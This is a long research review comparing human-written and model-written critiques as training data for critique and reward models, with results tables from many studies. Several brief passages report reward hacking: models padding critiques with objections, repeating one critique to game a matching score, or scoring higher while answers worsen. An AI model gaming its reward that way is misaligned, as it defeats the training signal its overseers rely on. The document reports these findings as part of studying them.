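When Auto-J was compared with LLaMA 2 Chat, GPT-4 favored it clearly more than people did, and when it was compared with Vicuna, clearly less. Across the six comparisons, Auto-J's share averages 78.5% with GPT-4 as judge and 77.1% with people, so there is no sign that GPT-4 generally inflates Auto-J's results. The comparison with GPT-4 itself is the least informative, because GPT-4 could favor both its own critiques and its student's, and the two biases could cancel out.

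Some of Auto-J's other results had no human check. When Auto-J chose the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 rated Auto-J's choices higher than those of several other models. Auto-J's ranking of chatbots also correlated at 0.97 with GPT-4's. These results show that Auto-J learned to agree with its teacher, GPT-4, but they don't show whether GPT-4's judgments were right.

Shepherd's evaluation gives more reason for concern. GPT-4 and people both graded critiques from 1 to 7. The human averages printed in the paper don't match its results for the seven test sets, so these are recalculated from those results:

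| Model | GPT-4's grade | Human grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 4.69 | 2.82 | 1.87 |
| SelFee | 5.49 | 3.60 | 1.89 |
| ChatGPT | 6.25 | 4.31 | 1.94 |
| Shepherd | 5.37 | 4.55 | 0.82 |

GPT-4 graded all four models higher than people did, but the gap was smallest for Shepherd, the only one that was neither an OpenAI model nor trained on an OpenAI model's output. This is what we would expect if GPT-4 favored models related to it.

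Wang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for SelFee's high grades. SelFee often made generic suggestions, such as adding examples to an answer that already had plenty, and GPT-4 graded these highly but people marked them down. People also saw the four critiques side by side, whereas GPT-4 graded each one alone.

When GPT-4 compared two critiques, it no longer consistently favored models related to it. It preferred Shepherd to ChatGPT 56% of the time, compared with 49.6% for people, and it also rated Shepherd more favorably against Alpaca than people did. Only SelFee still did better with GPT-4 than with people. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using GPT-4 to compare critiques, not to grade them separately.

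### Are human and forum critiques less biased?

Human critics also have systematic biases. For example, a tired labeler at OpenAI could save effort by rating a summary as flawless instead of writing a critique. HelpSteer3's agreement filter adds a bias toward obvious faults.

Appearances can also sway people. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting influenced both people and models. People also have gaps in their knowledge. One critique in Shepherd's evaluation changes the name of the chemical behind "old people smell" from nonenal to nonanal. Studies disagree about which of the two is involved, so even a careful reviewer could easily misjudge the critique.

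Shepherd's forum data is biased toward popular opinions and blunt wording because the filters relied on votes and phrases such as "wrong". Shepherd can also be blunt, as when it rejects an answer saying that frogs eat insects and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. Its correction, that some species mainly eat plants, is even more doubtful. Forum data may have encouraged this confidence, but one example can't prove it.

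Human data has the advantage of coming from many people. The quirks of HelpSteer3's 7,000 annotators partly cancel out, while all of UltraFeedback's critiques have the quirks of one model. But biases that the annotators share, such as the temptation to avoid extra work, don't cancel out. None of the bias tests above compares models trained on human critiques with models trained on GPT-4's critiques on the same answers, so it isn't clear which source is less biased overall.

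### Do several teachers cancel each other's biases?

Suppose three teachers are each wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 20% of the time.

Some biases differ between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second answer, while the models in *PRIMEAPE* leaned toward the first on average. Combining teachers with opposite biases might reduce position bias, though swapping the order of the answers is more reliable.

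Other weaknesses are widely shared. The 2026 models and the probability-only models in Lukassen and colleagues' tests tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. Related models may also favor one another. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of favoritism in nine of 12 pairings among models built on Qwen. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that models can agree because they learned from the same synthetic data.

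Liu and colleagues also trained students on mixed critiques from two teachers. On their test of bias toward GPT-4's answers, adding GPT-3.5's critiques to GPT-4's raised the student's accuracy only from 18.2% to 19.4%. Adding Qwen2.5-7B's critiques instead raised it to 33.5%, close to the 36.0% of a student that learned from Qwen2.5-7B alone.

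## Which source trains the better critique model in direct comparisons?

Error rates and biases matter to a developer mainly because they affect the trained critique model. To compare two sources directly, such as paid reviewers and GPT-4, a developer would have both criticize the same answers. The developer would then train two copies of the same base model, one on each source's critiques, using an equal number from each. An evaluator unrelated to either source would compare the two trained models.

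Each condition rules out another explanation for why one model writes better critiques than another. Its base model may be stronger, or it may have been trained on more examples or more suitable questions. If GPT-4 evaluates a model trained on GPT-4's critiques, it may give higher scores because the wording resembles its own. No published experiment comparing human and model-written critiques seems to meet all of these conditions, but several meet some.

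### Shepherd against SelFee

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared Shepherd with SelFee, two critique models built on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Shepherd was trained on about 8,000 critiques by forum users and paid reviewers, and SelFee on 178,000 examples generated by ChatGPT. On 352 answers, Shepherd's win rate was 59.7% with human judges and 53.0% with GPT-4 as the judge, apparently counting ties as half a win. The margin of error is about five points, so Shepherd's lead is clear with human judges but could be chance with GPT-4.

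SelFee was trained on some of the test questions, including 33 of the 50 in the AlpacaFarm test set. People preferred Shepherd 63% of the time on average on the three test sets without this overlap, compared with 57% on the other four. Shepherd also had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues saved 60 versions of it during training, picked three by reading their critiques of 20 other answers, and had GPT-4 choose the best.

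The two models had the same base model, and human evaluators judged their critiques, but their training data also differed in the number of examples, the questions and the answers. SelFee had also learned to answer questions and revise answers, which may be why it often answered the question instead of criticizing the answer. The result shows that a small, filtered set of human critiques can beat a much larger set from ChatGPT, but not that people write better critiques than ChatGPT.

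In human evaluation, Shepherd had a 49.6% win rate against ChatGPT, which falls to 46.7% if the Reddit questions, which suited Shepherd best, are excluded. This is weak evidence about training data because ChatGPT was a different and more capable base model. Shepherd's critiques received the top grade for helpful suggestions more often than ChatGPT's, although their verdicts were also wrong more often.

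In one example, a user asks for investments with no risk, and the answer recommends stocks, mutual funds, bonds and real estate. ChatGPT's critique rejects the answer because every investment carries some risk. Shepherd's critique also rejects it and suggests safer options, such as government bonds and certificates of deposit. The suggestions are useful, but ChatGPT explains more clearly that risk-free investments don't exist.

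### Adding paid critiques to other data

Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Shepherd on all of the forum data plus 100, 600 or 1,300 paid examples. GPT-4 judged the models' critiques on the 52 Reddit questions to be better as the number of paid examples grew. The paid examples seem to have added something the forum data lacked, even on questions that resembled it.

But none of these versions used paid data alone, so the test can't show whether 1,300 paid critiques would train a better model than 6,700 from forums. The total also grew from about 6,800 examples to 8,000, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data of any kind. Replacing forum examples with paid ones would have avoided this problem.

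Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, got the opposite result when they added the same paid critiques to a set written by GPT-4. They first trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 Chat as a judge on 3,000 or 5,000 of GPT-4's critiques. The judge then wrote critiques of 1,000 new answers by the original LLaMA 2 Chat. They trained the original model on those critiques, using a method that makes it less likely to produce the words at fault.

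| Critiques used to improve LLaMA 2 Chat | AlpacaEval win rate | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 by the judge trained on 5,000 examples | 85.3% | 48.5% |
| 1,000 by GPT-4 | 89.8% | 50.6% |
| Shepherd's 1,317 paid critiques | 90.7% | 52.6% |

The judge trained on 3,000 examples helped little. When trained on 5,000, its critiques produced about half the improvement that GPT-4's did. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval results, but the pattern is similar on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that has fixed answers.

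When Xu and colleagues also trained the judge on Shepherd's critiques, which paid reviewers had written, the judge got worse. In one case, it rejected the answer 100 and said that the correct answer was 100. They suspect that Shepherd's mathematics and reasoning problems were too hard for a model of this size. The judge may also have got worse because, unlike the paid reviewers, it could not see the correct answer.

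The table somewhat supports the second explanation, because the same paid critiques worked very well when used to improve the answering model directly. They seem to have been good critiques that were hard for a small model to imitate. But Xu and colleagues give no measurements of how much worse the judge became.

### MultiCritique: four critics and one editor

The largest comparison of critique datasets includes only model-written ones. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, introduced a method called MultiCritique, which combines critiques from four models. Several of them had also built the *CriticEval* benchmark. The method works as follows:

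1. Eleven models answer 10,700 questions from existing datasets. The researchers pick three answers of different quality for each question, mostly with the help of a reward model, which gives about 32,100 answers.
2. GPT-4 describes what each question asks for and writes criteria for a good answer. Except in mathematics and code, it also writes a reference answer.
3. GPT-4, Claude Instant, Qwen1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B each list single flaws in the answer. Every entry gives the flaw's location, description and severity, the criterion it violates, and a suggested fix. The models don't see each other's lists, because early trials showed that they were easily swayed.
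4. GPT-4 grades each entry. A correct entry gets no penalty, an invented flaw gets 5 points, and a wrong description or a bad suggestion gets 4. Smaller mistakes get 1 or 2.
5. GPT-4 merges the good entries into one critique, repairs or drops the others, and adds a summary and a score from 1 to 10. The student learns to imitate this critique along with the material from step 2.
6. For reinforcement learning, the researchers pair critiques of the same answer whose total penalties differ by more than 5. Four small models each revise the answer eight times with each critique. A pair stays in the data only if the critique with the lower penalty leads to better revisions on average.

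The last step matters because a critique is penalized for false remarks but not for missed flaws. Suppose one critique lists six real flaws and misdescribes two others, for a penalty of 8. Another lists only one real flaw and has no penalty, so it counts as the better one. But the first would probably lead to better revisions, and if it does, the last step drops the pair. About 19,700 pairs passed.

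Lan and colleagues then trained the same model, InternLM2-7B-Chat, on each of four datasets:

| Training data | Examples | Correlation with people's scores | Critique quality (1–10) | Correct revisions | Revision quality (1–10) | Right-or-wrong F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.388 | 3.73 | 14.5% | 3.32 | 24.7 |
| Auto-J | 4,400 | 0.454 | 3.56 | 14.6% | 3.47 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 257,000 | 0.530 | 4.42 | 15.8% | 3.54 | 58.7 |
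| Prometheus | 100,000 | 0.330 | 2.54 | 18.8% | 4.57 | 49.8 |
| MultiCritique | 32,100 | 0.582 | 5.71 | 19.3% | 5.78 | 75.2 |
| MultiCritique, then reinforcement learning | 32,100, plus 19,700 pairs | 0.633 | 6.07 | 19.3% | 6.33 | 75.7 |

GPT-4 gave the two quality ratings. The correct revisions are for mathematics and coding problems. All columns use CriticEval except the last, which uses CriticBench, a benchmark of reasoning problems.

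MultiCritique did best on every measure, although Prometheus's dataset has three times as many examples and UltraFeedback has eight times as many. It also did better at most sizes when Lan and colleagues trained on equal numbers of examples. But its examples are far longer, averaging about 16,500 tokens compared with fewer than 900 for UltraFeedback, apparently because the token count includes the criteria and other added material. In total, Lan and colleagues count 531 million tokens in MultiCritique's imitation data and 227 million in UltraFeedback.

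The added material explains part of the lead. Without it, the rating for critique quality fell from 5.71 to 5.12, still above UltraFeedback's 4.42. The share of correct revisions fell from 19.3% to 13.9%, lower than for any other dataset. Removing only the reference answers lowered this share to 16.4%. This drop is odd because the training examples for mathematics and code never had reference answers, so some of these differences may be noise.

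When Lan and colleagues skipped the revision test, reinforcement learning lowered critique quality from 5.71 to 4.84. GPT-4's penalties alone were evidently a poor guide to which critique was better.

The table also compares Auto-J, a small, carefully made GPT-4 dataset, with UltraFeedback, a large, simple one. UltraFeedback beat Auto-J on four of the five measures. But when Lan and colleagues tested the models that the datasets' creators had trained from versions of LLaMA 2, the Auto-J model beat UltraCM, the model trained on UltraFeedback, on all five. Those two models also differed in how they were trained, but the reversal is still a reason not to rank datasets by results on one base model.

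### Changing only the critique writer

To test how much the four critic models mattered, Lan and colleagues trained five student models on the same questions and answers. Four of them each learned to reproduce one critic's lists of flaws, and the fifth learned to reproduce the merged lists. This is one of the cleanest comparisons available because almost everything else stayed the same.

| Who wrote the critiques | Correlation with people's scores | Critique quality | Correct revisions | Revision quality |
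|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, merged by GPT-4 | 0.597 | 5.17 | 20.9% | 6.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 | 5.07 | 18.4% | 5.87 |
| Claude Instant | 0.568 | 5.01 | 19.0% | 5.79 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.573 | 4.89 | 17.7% | 5.81 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.547 | 4.84 | 17.5% | 5.82 |

The best and worst single critics differ by only 0.23 points in critique quality, while MultiCritique and UltraFeedback differ by 1.29. Most of MultiCritique's lead over the older datasets must therefore come from its questions, answers and added material rather than from better critics. However, every student model learned from GPT-4's criteria and reference answers, which probably made the critics look more alike than they were.

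GPT-4 also wrote the criteria, supplied one of the four lists, graded all four including its own, merged them, and then rated the students' critiques. The other three models could point out flaws that GPT-4 had overlooked, but GPT-4 would drop or rewrite any objection it wrongly rejected. Still, the merged lists also did better on the two measures that don't rely on GPT-4's ratings, so any bias GPT-4 has toward its own edits doesn't fully explain their small advantage.

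### How much does a stronger critic help?

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, found much larger differences between critics. They took 5,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and had six models criticize each answer. A reward model then learned to read an answer together with its critique and return a number. They repeated this with three starting models. The table gives the share of all 2,985 pairs on RewardBench that each reward model judged correctly, recalculated from the results for each category:

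| Who wrote the critiques | LLaMA 2 7B | Command 35B | Command R 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 53.2% | 62.9% | 77.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | 44.6% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Command R | 55.8% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7% | 63.4% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA 2 70B Chat | 58.9% | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| Command R+ | 61.4% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.1% | 74.7% | 77.2% |

For the first two starting models, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped most, while the smallest critic's critiques helped little or did harm. Training Command 35B on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4's critiques worked better than training it on 200,000 pairs without critiques. But no critic improved Command R, a further-trained version of Command 35B. Ye and colleagues suggest that Command R had already learned from so many human preferences that critiques could add little.

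The same critic also wrote critiques of the test answers. A reward model trained with GPT-4's critiques was therefore also given GPT-4's critique of each test answer, which may explain much of its advantage. The experiment shows that a good critique helps a weak model judge an answer. It doesn't test whether imitating good critiques produces a good critic, because the reward models never wrote critiques themselves.

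In a more recent experiment, *RM-Distiller* (2026) found no advantage for GPT-4o over Qwen3-14B as the teacher of the same 3-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model scored 79.5 and 61.1 on two measures when taught by GPT-4o, and 80.2 and 62.7 when taught by Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B is an open model and probably much smaller than GPT-4o, but it is also about a year newer.

### The same source with different instructions or wording

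The instructions given to a critic can matter even when the critic stays the same. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 criticize the answers to 1,000 UltraFeedback questions again, using their own prompt. They then used the old and new critiques to improve two answering models, and the new critiques worked better for both models on all five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues explain that UltraFeedback's critiques contained too much praise, while their method required critiques that identified which words were wrong.

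Selection within one source can also help. In *FeedEval* (2026), Chu, Kim and Yi filtered model-written feedback on essays for specificity, helpfulness and validity. Models that learned to score essays from the filtered feedback scored them better.

Code review offers a nearly controlled comparison of human-written and model-written text. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 20,000 human comments on code to be clearer, shorter and more polite. It then trained one copy of DeepSeek-6.7B on the original comments and another on the rewritten ones. The copy trained on rewritten comments scored higher on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference.

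This experiment changed only the wording of the comments, since a person had still found the problem in the code. Standardized comments are also easier to match word for word, so a higher BLEU score doesn't mean that the model found more bugs. A follow-up, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), kept good human comments as they were and rewrote only the rest, to preserve some of the variety in human writing.

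Better wording doesn't make every mined comment useful for training. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) cites earlier evidence that cleaning datasets of mined comments only partly improves the models trained on them. Some comments can't be derived from the few lines of code that the model sees, so it can't learn anything reliable from them even when they are well written.

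### What changes with newer base models

Many of these results come from base models released in 2023 or early 2024, and general-purpose models soon caught up with the specialized critics. In Lan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B reached an F1 score of 70.7 on CriticBench without special training as a critic. The specialized critics Auto-J and UltraCM scored 67.4 and 59.4, although both were larger, with 13 billion parameters. On this test, using a newer base model helped more than training on either critique dataset.

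Human critiques can still help newer models, but not always. In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues trained two models released in 2025 to imitate 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3. They measured how often each model picked the better of two answers, averaged over seven benchmarks. Gemma 3 12B improved from 63.1% to 65.2%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. On RewardBench 2, one of the seven, the critiques raised Gemma's accuracy by almost 9 points and lowered Qwen's by 6. They didn't train either model on model-written critiques of the same answers, so the results don't show whether critiques from GPT-4 or a newer model would have worked better.

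Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *GoodPoint*, found that human peer reviews improved Qwen3-8B as a critic of scientific papers. They trained it on criticisms that authors had accepted and promised to act on. To test it, they looked for its criticisms among those that several human reviewers had made of the same paper:

| Model | Share of its criticisms that matched | Share of the reviewers' criticisms it found |
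|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitating reviews | 13.8% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

This test favors a model trained on human reviews. On another test, Mun and colleagues filtered the criticisms for quality and predicted whether authors would accept and act on them. The imitation-trained model's success rate was 9.2%, compared with 8.0% before training and 45.8% for GPT-5.2. Further training on pairs of good and bad criticisms raised it to 14.7%. Mun and colleagues didn't train a version on critiques generated by GPT-5.2, which would have been the natural comparison.

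Researchers could run a cleaner test by having a current model criticize the same answers that HelpSteer3's annotators did. The difficult part would be choosing an evaluator. For mathematics and code, they could check whether revised answers are correct, which favors neither source. For general chat, they would need human judges who hadn't written any of the training critiques.

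## Do human critiques help more as a standard for scoring than as text to imitate?

Imitating 12,000 human critiques made Gemma 3 12B better at judging answers but made Qwen3-4B worse. Several projects from 2026 instead use human critiques to score critiques that the model writes in its own words. Another model compares each critique with what a person wrote about the same answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the points they share. These projects mainly respond to a problem with outcome rewards, which can reinforce a flawed critique when the model guesses the right verdict.

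### What a lucky guess earns

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives an example in which a user asks for ads for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". Human critics preferred the second of two answers. They noted that the first never mentions the name Tips, runs over 100 characters and uses hashtags, and that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also picked the second answer. o3 made three of the humans' four points, while o3-mini made none of them and instead praised the emojis and the heading that promised ads under 100 characters. An outcome reward would score both critiques equally because both models picked the answer that the humans preferred.

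Most of these projects train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several critiques of the same pair, and training makes critiques with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose six of eight critiques reach the right verdict, but only two of the six give sound reasons. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.75, so all six are reinforced equally, at 0.25 above the average. If all eight verdicts are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the pair, even if only one critique found the real flaw.

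Training on outcome rewards can even make critiques worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a model recovered 25.1% of the human critics' points on HelpSteer3 before this training and 21.1% after. On a separate creative writing set, the share fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. The share of the model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, saw a similar effect in Qwen3-14B. Outcome rewards raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that it reached for the wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The smaller Qwen3-8B showed no such decline in reasoning on HelpSteer3, so outcome rewards don't always have this effect.

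### RM-NLHF: a bonus for the right reasons

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba introduced RM-NLHF, short for reward modeling from natural language human feedback. It gives each critique one of three rewards:

- **Badly formatted output:** −1
- **Wrong verdict:** 0
- **Right verdict:** 1 + λ × process reward

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the process reward is either 1 or 0. To set the reward, GPT-5 mini first picks out the core points in the model's critique and the human one. A core point is a reason strong enough to justify the verdict by itself. If the person found a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, only that error counts. GPT-5 mini then computes an F1 score from the matching points, and the process reward is 1 if the score is above 0.5.

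For example, suppose the person made two core points and the model made three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the critique gets no bonus. With two matches, F1 is 0.8 and the critique gets the bonus. A critique with the wrong verdict gets no bonus even if some of its points match, because wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

The model exploited early versions of this reward. When Wang and colleagues scored critiques by recall alone, the model listed as many objections as possible. When they used F1, it repeated the same critique after long training. They now tell GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of 0.

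Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, which uses the two answers and a critique to predict the reward that a comparison with a human critique would have given. If the verdict is right, the bonus is the amount by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1. Since the critique model's output changes during training, MetaRM also trains on newly scored critiques at every step.

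In a test of MetaRM, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with half of HelpSteer3's human critiques withheld. Its average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 53.5% when training on the pairs without critiques used only outcome rewards, 54.9% with a fixed MetaRM, and 55.5% with a MetaRM that kept learning.

In the full experiment, the process reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but that is the average of only six of the seven benchmarks. The trained model's critiques also contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 after outcome rewards alone. They used words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

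### No reward without the right reasons

A lucky guess still earns 1 under RM-NLHF, which is at least half of the maximum. Two methods from February 2026 are stricter.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a method that Li and colleagues later called RC-GRPO, after "rationale consistency". The model lists its reasons in order of importance, and another model matches them one to one with the human critics' points, so one broad remark can't count as several matches. The reward is a score for the reasons multiplied by 1 if the verdict is right or 0 if it is wrong, so a right verdict without any matching reasons gets no reward.

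The score for the reasons is their average precision. For each matching reason, this takes the share of matches among the reasons listed so far, adds up these shares, and divides by the number of human points. Suppose the critics made four points and the model gives three reasons, of which the first and third match:

score = (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

The score is 0.50 if the two matching reasons come first and 0.29 if they come last. It therefore rewards critiques that put the most important points first.

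The researchers trained two models on HelpSteer3 with this reward and again with an outcome reward, and kept everything else the same:

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

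This is the cleanest evidence that human critiques contain useful information that the verdicts lack, because both versions of each model learned from the same pairs. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, but the gains there amount to 32 and 22 more correct verdicts. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

R-Align gives a critique a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and, according to a checking model, it covers the decisive reasons in a reference critique. Otherwise the reward is 0. After Qwen3-14B was trained this way, 29.2% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3 had the wrong reasons, compared with 46.9% after training with outcome rewards. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 76.3%.

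However, R-Align's reference critiques are only partly human. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro merged three people's reviews into one. The other datasets recorded only which answer was better, so Gemini-3-Pro took that verdict and wrote the reasons itself. Wrong labels therefore carry the same risk as when o3 rewrote critiques for RM-R1. Lai and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of reference, so their results don't show how much the human reviews contributed.

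### EnGRICH: predicting what a person would look for

MetaRM predicts a single number. EnGRICH, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, predicts the points that a good critique should make. They trained it on 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 had human critiques and 48,000 had only verdicts. It works as follows:

1. Qwen3.7-Max, a large model from Alibaba, turns each human critique into a short list of key points.
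2. A second model, the rubric writer, learns to produce such a list from the question and the two answers alone. It can then write one for pairs that no person has criticized.
3. A third model, the checker, reads the critique in training and marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. "Incorrect" means that the critique contradicts the point.
4. The marks determine the process reward.

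Li and colleagues call this reward Keypoint-F1. If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, it is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a list has five points, and a critique matches three, misses one and gets one wrong. Its score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 6 / (6 + 2), or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The full reward has the same form as in RM-NLHF, with λ set to 0.5, so a critique with a score of 0.67 and a correct verdict gets a reward of 1.33.

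The formula counts only mistakes about points on the list, so a critique that covers all five points and then adds a made-up sixth flaw still gets a perfect score.

The marks also serve as hints. When all eight critiques of a pair reach the wrong verdict, they all earn 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. EnGRICH then gives the model one of its failed critiques and the marked list, but not the right verdict, and has it write a new critique. If the new critique reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed one.

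The rubric writer's training continues too. It gets a higher reward when its rubric scores critiques with right verdicts above critiques with wrong ones. For pairs with human critiques, the rubric should also rank the model's critiques in the same order as the human points do.

### Imitation and rewards compared

Li and colleagues also trained the same two models in other ways. These are the average accuracies over the seven benchmarks:

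| Training | Data | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.91% | 63.10% |
| Imitation of human critiques | 12,000 pairs with critiques | 61.41% | 65.20% |
| RC-GRPO | The same 12,000 pairs | 65.86% | 66.60% |
| Outcome reward | 60,000 pairs, verdicts only | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 pairs, 12,000 with critiques | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 pairs, 12,000 with critiques | 69.22% | 70.32% |

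EnGRICH beat imitation by 7.8 points for Qwen and 5.1 for Gemma. But a plain outcome reward also beat imitation, by 4.5 and 2.2 points, without using any human critiques. Both methods had five times as many training pairs as imitation, so neither comparison is fair.

RC-GRPO is a fairer comparison because it used the same 12,000 examples. It beat imitation by 4.5 points for Qwen and 1.4 for Gemma. These gains are the best available evidence that human critiques are more useful as a standard for scoring than as text to copy, at least for picking the better answer.

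Even so, the comparison changes more than how the critiques are used. RC-GRPO also rewards the right verdict and trains the model on critiques it generates itself, and both might have helped without any human text. Training with only an outcome reward on just those 12,000 pairs would have shown how much they helped. The table also doesn't include a model trained first to imitate the critiques and then with rewards, as RM-R1 and DeepCritic were with critiques from stronger models.

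RM-NLHF barely beat the outcome reward with Qwen and did slightly worse with Gemma. Li and colleagues used different models and a third as many human critiques as its developers had, so this isn't a strict replication. But it suggests that a bonus based on human critiques doesn't reliably add much to verdicts.

### How much of the gain comes from the human critiques?

EnGRICH doesn't give up on imitation, since its rubric writer starts by imitating key points taken from human critiques. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. These are the averages for Gemma, calculated from their results on the seven benchmarks:

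| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.32% |
| No second attempts with hints | 69.29% |
| No process reward, but hints kept | 68.15% |
| Process reward and hints only for the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.36% |
| Rubric writer stops learning after imitating the human points | 66.68% |
| Outcome reward only | 67.44% |

Two of these versions did no better than the plain outcome reward. In one, the human standard applied only to the pairs that people had written critiques for. In the other, the rubric writer covered all 60,000 pairs but learned only from the human critiques. The human critiques helped only when the rubric writer also learned from verdicts and applied its lists to the other 48,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues had also found that giving a bonus on only some pairs worked badly, and they suspect that the mixed rewards conflicted.

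A further experiment shows that the human critiques matter. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same 60,000 pairs and verdicts each time, with human critiques for 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of the pairs. Accuracy and the quality of both the critiques and the key points rose with the number of human critiques, and even the smaller sets helped. The checker barely improved, so Li and colleagues suggest that an untrained model could replace it. The experiment stopped at 12,000 human critiques, so it doesn't show where the benefit would level off.

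### Do better critiques train better answers?

Developers mostly want these models to supply rewards for training other models, and the results for that use are encouraging. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a model trained with its method's rewards scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of Arena Hard, while one trained with an outcome-only reward model scored 62.0%. The scores on difficult requests were closer, at 21.2% and 19.1%. EnGRICH's rewards raised the rate at which a small Qwen model followed instructions correctly from 84.8% to 87.1%, while rewards from the outcome-only version lowered it to 83.7%.

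Lai and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicted its usefulness for training. RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. A model trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, while one trained on RRM-32B's verdicts gave much worse answers even as its reward kept rising.

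Across the reward models tested, the quality of the trained model's answers had a correlation of 0.37 with the reward model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.95 with how often the reward model got both the verdict and the reasons right. The comparison included only a handful of reward models, mostly built on Qwen3, so the 0.95 correlation may be lower for a wider range of models.

### Models still do the comparing

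All four methods use at least one other model to turn the human critique into a reward. That model may extract the points, merge several reviews or determine what counts as a match, and any mistakes it makes become part of the training signal.

The limited evidence on these helper models is mostly reassuring. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, GPT-5 split human critiques into separate points for the test set, and the researchers found the results faithful in the 93 cases they inspected. Replacing the model that matched the points with a stronger one hardly changed the scores, which shows that the two models give similar results but not that those results match human judgments. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini-3-Pro's decisions with human ones on only 53 critiques and got an F1 score of 0.90. Gemini was too expensive to use during training, so they used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from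 OpenAI, whose decisions on HelpSteer3 matched Gemini's with an F1 score of 0.84.

### What if the model is right and the person missed it?

A valid objection that is missing from the human critique gets no credit under any of these methods, and it can lower the reward. In RM-NLHF, an extra core point reduces precision. In RC-GRPO, it reduces the score if the model lists it before a matching reason. EnGRICH doesn't count it unless the rubric writer thought of the same point.

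The ads for Tips show how easily this could happen. The human critics took "Tips" to be a product name and "count limit 100" to mean 100 characters. But the user may have been offering a tip, to play your game in advance, and may have meant 100 words. The first answer fits that reading better because it keeps the advice and leaves out the name, but a model that defended it for that reason would get no credit.

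Lai and colleagues acknowledge that there can be several valid reasons for the same verdict, but think this matters little in practice. If valid alternatives were common, they argue, strong models would fail their check more often, but the strongest models rarely do. GPT-5 with reasoning, for example, gave the wrong reasons for only 11.7% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3.

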